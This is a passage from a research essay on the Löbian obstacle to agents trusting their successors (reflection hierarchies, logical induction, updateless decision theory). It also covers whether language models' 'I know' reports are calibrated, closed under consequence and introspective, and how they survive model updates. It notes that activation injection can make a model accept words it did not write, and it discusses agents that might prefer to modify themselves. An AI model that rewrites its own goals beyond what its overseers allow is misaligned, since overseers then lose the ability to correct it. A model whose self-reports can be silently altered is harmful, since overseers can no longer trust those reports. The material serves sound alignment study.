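Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe sequences of agents whose theories never get weaker than a fixed theory. Suppose the agents reason in the theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each theory contains PA, and each Uₙ also has the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁. Every agent can then approve its successor without having the reflection principle for its own theory.

This first attempt is inconsistent. Raising every index in a U₀ proof by one gives a U₁ proof, and PA can prove this. So for any arithmetical sentence A, U₀ proves that if U₀ proves A, then U₁ proves A and A is therefore true. This means U₀ proves its own reflection principle for these sentences.

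The repair adds a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the usual set theory. The new axioms of Uₙ are

ψ(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves A, then A).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by decoding n. Agent n checks the number n and then trusts its successor. But U₀ can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, so it can't show that raising the indices always works.

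U₀ is consistent if ZF is. Suppose U₀ proved a falsehood. The axioms of PA are true, so one of U₀'s new axioms would be false. Then ψ(0) would be true and U₁ would also prove a falsehood. The same argument gives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, which together imply that ZF is consistent. This argument can be formalized in ZF. So if U₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

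The drawback is that U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. U₀ proves that if ZF is consistent, then raising the indices works and U₀'s own reflection principle holds. Let A be "ZF is inconsistent", and suppose U₀ proves A. If ZF is consistent, then A is true by reflection. If ZF is inconsistent, then A is true because that is what it states. This argument can be formalized in U₀, so U₀ proves "if U₀ proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, U₀ proves A.

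Each agent therefore proves, for each number separately, that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and also proves that some number does. Like Gorbow's KT, the agent's theory is ω-inconsistent, but here the false theorem is about numbers. If a successor plans to back up the log once a program finds a contradiction in ZF, the agent can prove that the backup will happen, although the search will never end.

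Another of their constructions avoids this false theorem. Every agent has the same theory, which adds to PA a constant k and the axioms

if k > 0 and the theory proves A(k), then A(k − 1).

The axioms don't specify k. They are all true when k is 0, because the condition k > 0 then fails. If they are all true when k is n, then everything the theory proves is true when k is n, so the axioms are also true when k is n + 1. Therefore k can be as large as the designers like.

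Suppose each agent must prove that the log will survive the next k upgrades. Its successor's proof guarantees only k − 1 upgrades, which is enough because the successor starts one upgrade later. But the agent can't prove that the log will survive indefinitely, and k has no clear meaning for it. It behaves as though its trust will run out after some unknown number of upgrades.

### Is the obstacle real?

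*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent doesn't need to prove its logic sound in order to trust a successor. A theorem's truth depends on what its symbols stand for, and no set of rules for manipulating symbols can determine that. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason correctly from the rules it has and still reach false conclusions about chess.

Any agent that acts on its own proofs thus already relies on an unproved belief that their conclusions are true. The post's author calls this belief "metalogical", keeps it outside the logic, and wants the agent to test it by experience. Because the belief is about the logic rather than a particular agent, it also covers a successor's proofs.

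In the comments, a critic replied that this only produces a stronger logic. If L is the original logic and L′ is L plus the belief that L is sound, an agent with L′ can trust agents that use L but not those that use L′, including itself. Adding the belief repeats the step from one level of the hierarchy to the next.

The author answered that the agent can accept only its successor's proofs in L, without trusting everything the successor believes. The successor may then use L′, or even an inconsistent extension of L. The critic objected that the agent must still decide whether to delegate. If it also acts only on proofs in L, it can't make that decision, because L does not prove that proofs in L are reliable.

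The compression example shows how far the author's answer works. Let L be PA and L′ be T₁. T₁ proves that a successor is safe if it runs only programs that PA proves lossless. An agent that may act on proofs in T₁ can therefore approve this successor, whatever else the successor believes. But to appoint another successor by the same reasoning, the first successor must also act on proofs in T₁. The agent then needs the reflection principle for T₁, which it lacks. So the proposal suits an assistant that only proves theorems or compresses files, but not a line of successors.

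The author also objected that a definition of trust must be wrong if agents can't trust themselves under it. The critic later conceded having been too stubborn about a definition that forces the obstacle, but still did not understand the alternative. The author has a point about the word "trust", since people rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound. However, the author accepted the mathematics and said the metalogical belief does not change the agent's reasoning. An agent under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's approval rule would therefore still refuse to build its equal.

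Designers could also avoid the problem by not letting the agent change everything. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the system built on it becomes very capable. The agent with the log, for example, could have a permanent rule to accept any successor with the same axioms and approval rule. The designers would have to justify the rule from outside, and the agent couldn't use it to approve new axioms.

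### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues note that he did not go on to construct agents that trust their successors.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, studied an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. They proved that some coherent assignment P, one that obeys the usual laws of probability, satisfies the following principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

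if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The agent thus knows each of its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. This keeps self-referential sentences from causing contradictions. Let G be equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1/2". If that probability, P(G), were 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(G) is below 1/2 and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, for example, but can't tell whether it is below 1/2.

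This result concerns what the agent knows about its own probabilities. It doesn't imply that a sentence is likely to be true if a successor gives it a high probability. The proof also gives no usable program for finding P, and Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible.

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor dealt with both problems in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities Pₙ to sentences on each day n and revises them as a theorem prover supplies new theorems. The probabilities can be treated as prices of bets, and the defining condition is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

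Such a program comes to trust its later probabilities. Let φₙ be a sentence it considers on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let pₙ be a probability, such as 0.9. Let Iₙ be 0 if the later probability of φₙ is at most pₙ and 1 if it exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ, with a straight line in between. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ),

where Eₙ is the program's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and as 0 otherwise. For example, if the program is 50% sure that its later probability will be clearly above 0.9, it gives a probability of at least about 0.45 to "that will happen, and φₙ is true". Roughly, it expects φₙ to be at least 90% likely in the cases where its later self will think so. It doesn't need to know how its later self will reach that conclusion.

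The margin δₙ is needed because φₙ might be equivalent to "my probability on day f(n) will not be above 0.9". If that probability were just above 0.9, φₙ would be false, so a sharp cutoff could make the inequality fail.

The sign ≳ means that the left-hand side may fall short of the right-hand side, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't specify a date by which the shortfall must be small, so the inequality could fail badly on every day up to day one million. Demski and colleagues stress that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that must decide today whether to hand over its log can't tell from the theorem whether today is late enough. The theorem also covers only later days of the same program, so trusting a successor with a new algorithm would need a separate argument.

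### Not wanting to change

Demski and colleagues define trust by what an agent prefers rather than by what it can prove. An agent trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if the agent keeps them over time because it has no motive to change them. They call their results mathematical sketches.

Many ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads keeps its $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse would want to rewrite itself. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

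One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that two policies have the same expected value if they lead to the same outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good one that behaves the same without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has planned everything beforehand and doesn't have to trust a later self to work anything out.

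The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and it knows which attempt it is on. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it will press red now, although pressing green both times would earn more.

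If such problems are absent, UDT 1.0 also has no strict preference for self-modification. The main theorem considers a modification that forces one particular later choice:

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as a harmless action that looks the same from outside, followed by the forced choice.
2. This is worth no more than the best harmless action followed by the best later choice.
3. The agent expects the choice that its later self will calculate to be best to be at least as valuable as the choice that really is best.
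4. It knows that its later self will make the choice it calculates to be best.
5. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best harmless action.

Step 1 assumes that the environment rewards only behaviour. The theorem also requires a modification to change exactly one later choice without forcing further modifications. Another assumption rules out coordination problems between the two choices.

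Step 3 is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the agent must reason about its own expectations without the limits that real agents have. Logical induction might supply such limits, but updateless decisions depend on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues suggest ways to improve these beliefs, but they only conjecture a theorem for such agents.

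The theorems also do not establish whether the agent's properties are good. An agent that wants to delete its log could satisfy every assumption and still want to delete it. An agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may still do so if it is indifferent.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a self-published follow-up that was online by June 2026, weakens step 3. The argument uses this step only once, so if the agent's expectation there is too low by at most ε, a modification can look better than the best harmless action by at most ε. The follow-up then considers an agent that learns the values of its choices over many rounds. The average error approaches zero under further assumptions, including one about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other.

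The average error can approach zero even though large errors never stop. For example, the agent might be badly wrong in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and it could make a permanent change in any one of them. Demski and colleagues expect that better theorems will still have to restrict permanent changes, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of such a change in finite time.

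## Checking whether a language model's reports meet the premises

Suppose the designers replace the theorem prover with a language model, which answers questions and writes "I know p" in the log whenever it marks an answer as known. Developers make such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, then adjusting them further so that its answers please people or pass automatic grading. Nobody gives it axioms about K. Its reports may therefore be false, it may miss what follows from them, and its use of "I know" may reflect only habits of phrasing. Researchers have tested for all three problems, mostly for other reasons, on particular models at particular times.

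### How often "I know" is right

Early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models could judge their own answers. One method, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), was to read the probability that a model gave to the word "True" or to "IK", short for "I know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that the 2022 study found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other percentages.

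Calibration is much weaker than factivity, which allows no errors. A perfectly calibrated model that marks lines as known at 99% confidence gets one line in a hundred wrong on average. If its errors are independent, a log of 100 such lines has only a 37% chance of containing no error.

Some newer models are not even calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered physical scenes, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model also gave a probability that its answer was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a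 wrong one. Lower scores are better, and picking one of the four options at random with a stated probability of 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and it was severely overconfident about physical scenes and book quotations.

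The Brier score measures more than calibration, though. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated and still scores worse than Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 gets more answers right. The designers of the log instead need the share of right answers among those the model gives with, say, at least 95% confidence. Even that would not help much with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

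*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models make confident mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first phase of training. A program that looks up answers in a correct database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no mistakes, but it answers far fewer questions.

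Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

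"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

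Designers could use the same rule for the log, with a target of 0.99 or higher. This would make false lines rarer, provided the model can estimate its own chance of being right. For arithmetic, they could do better by admitting only lines with a formal proof that a separate program has checked. Factivity would then hold for those lines if the axioms are true, even if the model is unreliable. But K would describe the proof checker and its axioms, and the model would only find proofs.

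### Drawing simple consequences

The best-known failure of closure is the reversal curse, named by Berglund, Tong and colleagues in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When they gave a trained model the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

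*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence of the form "A is B" can be reversed. For example, "Paris is a city" does not imply that every city is Paris. But each description in the experiment fitted only one person, so the reversal was valid, and it takes less reasoning than almost any other inference.

Other ways of training reduce the problem. In one reversal task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama got 0% right, while GLM, which has a different training objective, got about 80%. It is less clear that such models infer anything. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal worked only when training made the model predict the name as well as the description. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two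 directions as separate entries, whereas closure was supposed to spare the agent from storing each consequence separately.

A second kind of failure involves combining two facts. Suppose a model correctly reports who Anna's mother is and when that woman was born. It should also correctly report when Anna's mother was born. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested such two-hop questions in several languages and found that, in up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work that examined models' internals to find out why. Later layers often failed to use the connecting fact, here the mother's identity, even when the model had found it.

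More training doesn't reliably fix this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a task that required a model to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year. The largest standard models had 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They reached about 50% accuracy, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over the smaller models. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an artificial set of facts. The accuracy of one model design on two-hop questions rose and then fell during training, although the model could still recall both facts.

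Most of these experiments used fairly small models or asked for an answer without written steps, so they don't show that a leading model fails such questions when it can write out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning often makes a large difference. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, reliably finds the single D.

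For the theorem prover, K could mean "could prove, given time". For a language model, it could mean "would reach this answer if it wrote out its reasoning". But a model's reasoning, unlike a proof, may not preserve truth at every step. If each step is 99% reliable and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 50 steps is right only about 61% of the time.

One can also treat closure as an obligation. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), whoever asserts p becomes responsible for what others can infer from it and can't consistently deny those consequences. This holds only within the same context, so an answer about Euclidean geometry creates no obligation in hyperbolic geometry. The designers can easily test this version by asking the model about a simple consequence q whenever the log contains p. If the model denies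 q, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

### Whether a report depends on what it describes

The theorem prover writes "I know p" only after finding a proof, so the line depends on the proof. A language model might write the same words because people often write them in similar places. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while others have to infer it from your behaviour.

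Models can seem to have such access when they do not. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and one study found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may be inferring the answer from the instruction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by having other models guess the temperature from the same instruction and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

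Felix Binder and colleagues obtained a more positive result. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, because a model's judgments of whether sentences are grammatical match its own probabilities no better than they match another model's.

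Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly changed a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state as it processes text. To represent the concept of bread, he recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added a pattern like this to a model's activations, told the model that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

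At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Injections did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. In the successful trials, it reported an injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

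Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of the log. He put an unsuitable word, "bread", into a model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the text. But the experiment also shows that someone who can alter that state can make a model accept a line it did not write as its own.

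In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer another explanation for the injection results. A model might notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they also often reported an injected thought in the new condition. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly reported no intervention. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection and so did not reproduce the original result. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models this way because outsiders have no access to their activations.

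They also require that a model represent its own state as a state, not merely react to it. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. They would not call this introspection, even if the program were very accurate. Such a program would be good enough for the log if the threshold were reliable. Confusing injected thoughts with odd prompts is more serious, because it makes the report false.

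Two further replications found some effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in an open model, Qwen-32B, partly by looking at the probabilities of possible answers as well as the answer the model gave. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence of introspection that survived their controls, but argue that models detect that something has happened without detecting what it was. Such detection would not be enough for a log entry, which has to name the sentence the agent knows.

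*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) studies which parts of a model's internal state the model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it settled on soccer, but after they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", it named rugby.

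Across many categories, swapping these directions put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues then took fuller representations of concepts, made in the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into two parts. Swapping the part built from the word directions worked in 59% of trials, though it accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, while swapping the rest worked in 5%.

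The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, which partly explains the contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can't easily report most of what it represents. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "PA is consistent".

None of these injection experiments is about knowledge. For "I know p", the relevant internal state would be whatever indicates that p is likely to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a signal in model activations. It is well calibrated, but it lies almost at right angles to the direction that determines the confidence a model states, so the stated confidence reflects little of this information. The study therefore measures the internal signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match. Designers with access to the activations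 could do the same for the log, but "I know p" would then be more a measurement of the model than a report by it.

### Finding a definite set of known sentences

All the axioms assume that K(⌜p⌝) is either true or false. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since he was born in autumn. Even if one had been right, it would be odd to say that the model knew his birthday.

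Lederman and Mahowald describe the injection test as highly sensitive to the prompt, and Singh and colleagues found that models respond differently to different wordings. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. In the ConfidenceBench test, some models refused to give a certain word from a well-known book, mostly because of copyright.

"The model knows p" therefore needs a stated test. The designers could fix the wording of the question, ask it 100 times, and count p as known if the model affirms p and marks it as known in at least 95 runs. This gives K a definite meaning, but the threshold conflicts with closure. Suppose the model misses p in five runs and q in five other runs. It affirms both in only 90 runs, so by this test it may know p and know q without knowing "p and q". The designers could also fix the random choices, so that every question has exactly one answer.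 The model is then an ordinary program, and the sentences it marks as known form a definite set. But a slightly different question or another sequence of random choices would give a different set.

### Alexander's isolation experiment

Alexander proposes a thought experiment that would turn real agents into the idealised agents of his theorem about total endorsement. An experimenter commands the agents to do nothing but utter, in a fixed language, facts that they know, then immediately cuts them off from all outside information. The language has names for numbers, the predicate for ordinal notations and an operator Kᵢ for each agent i. Kᵢ(p) means that agent i would utter p if it were commanded and isolated in this way.

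The agents may use other knowledge to derive a fact. For example, agent 5 might remember that its mathematics professor called ε₀ an ordinal, and that it trusts the professor. It would then utter only that a certain program is a notation for an ordinal. If agent 4 knows that agent 5 trusts this professor, it can conclude that agent 5 knows the fact. But agent 4 can't conclude that the fact is true unless it trusts agent 5.

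This would be easier to arrange for a language model than for a person. The designers can run a copy without internet access and give it the command as a prompt, which is the kind of stated test K requires. They would still have to decide what to do when two runs produce different lists, and what "until further notice" means for a model that can process only a limited amount of text at once.

The bigger problem is that Alexander assigns ordinals only to well-behaved agents and says that there is little to say about the others. He acknowledges that an agent might utter "1 = 0" out of spite, or fall silent. It might utter A and "if A, then B" without ever getting to B, perhaps because its memory is limited. It might also repeat a falsehood because it trusted another agent that misbehaved. The experiment therefore selects agents that are already truthful and closed under consequence, rather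 than making them so. Any model with a limited memory will leave out some consequences, so on a strict reading no real model passes.

Waiting cannot confirm that an agent meets the premises. An agent that has uttered a million truths may utter a falsehood next, and a consequence it has not uttered today may appear tomorrow. The designers would need a proof about the agent's program, and they have no such proof for a trained model. The thought experiment explains what it would mean to speak of a language model's knowledge in Alexander's sense, but it gives no reason to think that his theorem applies to a language model.

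### The paradox without axioms

A contradiction is a relation between sentences, and a language model that has no axioms about K has nothing from which to derive one. Its behavior is simply a fact about it, but the knower paradox still limits what can be true of such a model.

Once the model's weights, the wording of the test and the random choices are fixed, the model is a program, so arithmetic can express the predicate K(x), meaning "the model marks sentence x as known in this test". The diagonal lemma then yields a sentence D equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝).

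- If it does, D is true. The model has marked a false sentence as known, so factivity fails.
- If it does not, ¬D is true. The model then either doesn't know the instance of factivity K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D, or it knows this instance but not its consequence ¬D. So either knowledge of factivity or closure fails.

This holds for every model, however well its developers train it. Nobody could run the test literally, since D would have to contain a description of all the model's weights. The designers could instead ask the model about the English sentence "You will not mark this sentence as known". If the model marks it as known, the sentence is false. If it does not, the sentence is true, and any onlooker can see that it is, but the model has failed to mark it as known.

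Sampling the model's words at random does not avoid the problem. Consider the sentence "You will mark this sentence as known in fewer than half of all runs". If the model marks it as known in at least half of all runs, the sentence is false. Otherwise the sentence is true, but the model fails to mark it as known in most runs.

This limit matters little for present models. A model that gives wrong birthdays and misses two-hop questions already violates factivity and closure many times, so one more failure on a strange sentence makes little difference. By Thomason's argument, an agent that is convinced of its own accuracy and reliably draws the consequences of its beliefs ends up believing everything, so a model's missed inferences may even protect it. The limit would matter to developers who had removed all the ordinary mistakes and wanted a model that satisfied all three principles without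 exception.

The paradox returns in its original form when someone writes factivity, knowledge of factivity and closure for a single K into a prompt and asks the model to reason from them. Depending on its training, the model may stop after deriving D and ¬D, or it may reject one of the principles. But if the designers connect the model to a program that logs whatever follows from the axioms in classical logic, that program can log 0 = 1.

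Indices block this derivation for a language model just as they do for the theorem prover, but they do not make the axioms true of the model. Suppose the log contains the false line "stage 0: I know that Kalai's birthday is 1 January". A reader with the axiom K₀(⌜p⌝) → p will conclude that Kalai was born on 1 January, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake unless the reader also has the right date.

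## Carrying reports across model updates

Suppose version 1 of a language model wrote "I know p" in the log, and version 2 has since replaced it. In the hierarchy, a later stage keeps everything the earlier stages knew and also knows that those things were true, so it can rely on the earlier report. Training guarantees neither. It adjusts the weights to improve answers on average, which can make some correct answers wrong, and it gives version 2 no premise about whether version 1's reports were true.

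### Right before the update, wrong after it

A negative flip is a question that the older version of a model answers correctly and the newer version gets wrong. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, which reduces such flips by training an adapter between the two versions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted flips in five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so no flip came from random sampling. In one flip, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

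The table covers 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU-Pro.

| Update | Change in accuracy | Share of the older version's right answers that the newer one got wrong | Share of questions only one version got right where it was the older one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | 46% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 29.1% | 52% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 28.3% | 45% |
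| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 points | 27.4% | 35% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 24.7% | 25% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Qwen2.5 got 1,245 questions right, and Qwen3 got about 63 more. Qwen3 got 365 of those 1,245 wrong, so it must have got about 428 right that Qwen2.5 had missed. Of the roughly 793 questions that only one version got right, the older version got 365.

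On school mathematics problems, the newer versions got wrong between 2.6% and 23.6% of the problems that the older versions got right. On a harder set, the newer Mistral got wrong 55.2% of the problems that the older one got right, although its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher. If a right answer counts as knowledge, each of these problems is an exception to K₀(⌜p⌝) → K₁(⌜p⌝), the principle that the agent keeps what it knew. Larger models that reason at length before answering may lose fewer right answers, but Sheng and Lu did not test any.

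It is hard to tell which answers an update has changed from right to wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the newer model's confidence is a fairly good guide if one already knows that the older answer was right. Given one flipped and one unflipped question, the newer model is less confident on the flipped one 82–85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which the designers of a log usually lack, the figure falls to 59–63%, where 50% is chance. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the older model. When they picked those questions using signals that compare the two versions, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points in three test cases.

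Some flips happen because a lucky guess did not repeat. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) try to subtract these by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options, there is one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so a model that is wrong on 20% of questions has guessed right on another 6.7%. If it is wrong on 30% after further training, they expect 30% of those lucky answers to turn wrong, which is 2% of all questions. (Their worked example subtracts about 4 points, which does not match their formula.) Subtracting 2 points may be too little, because a model that was guessing before the training is often still guessing at the same question afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time.

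With this correction, Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after further training. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, much less than earlier experiments had suggested, and larger models usually forgot less. Training models to follow instructions or to reason improved their mathematics, while the largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge. In a log, the gains do not offset the losses, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

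A model may also appear to have lost a fact because of how the test scores answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code wrapped their answers in Python, and others replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Such a model may still have the fact, but the designers' test would no longer count it as known.

### Errors that spread through the log

A log can accumulate errors even if nobody updates the model. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that saved their completed tasks and looked up similar ones when a new task came in. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned routes for a car, and one classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini throughout. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agent's output tended to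 resemble the old output, including its mistakes. The agent then saved the new output, so the mistakes could spread to later tasks.

With a fixed memory of 100 examples, the hospital agent got 16.9% of its tasks right. When it saved everything it did, its memory grew to 2,411 records and its accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it saved only results that matched the known right answers, its accuracy rose to 38.9%. When a language model judged which results to save, the hospital agent reached 31.4%, but the driving agent did worse than with its fixed memory.

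Whether it helps to delete bad records later also depends on the judge. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against known right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge.

Deleting a false rule may also come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes this as error reproduction. Suppose an agent in a simulated house stores the false rule that cups are always in the drawers, follows it, and stores a record of itself searching drawers. The designers then delete the rule, but the agent reads the old record and infers the rule again.

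Wang and colleagues tested what agents should store, using three models and three kinds of task. Agents that stored only records of their actions and the outcomes succeeded in 53.5% of test tasks on average. Agents that also stored the rules they had inferred succeeded in 49.3%. The best result, 59.9%, came from agents that stored only the records, worked out fresh advice when a task called for it, and then discarded that advice. In a direct comparison on household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. The experiments show that storing rules did harm in these settings, but Wang and colleagues claim only that their evidence is consistent with error reproduction as a cause.

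The theorem prover's log could safely drop the proofs to save space and keep only the conclusions, because every line had been proved. For a language model, these results favour keeping the evidence, such as the source it read or the output of the program it ran, and treating "I know p" as a summary that a later version of the model may have to redo.

### Is a growing model a series of theories?

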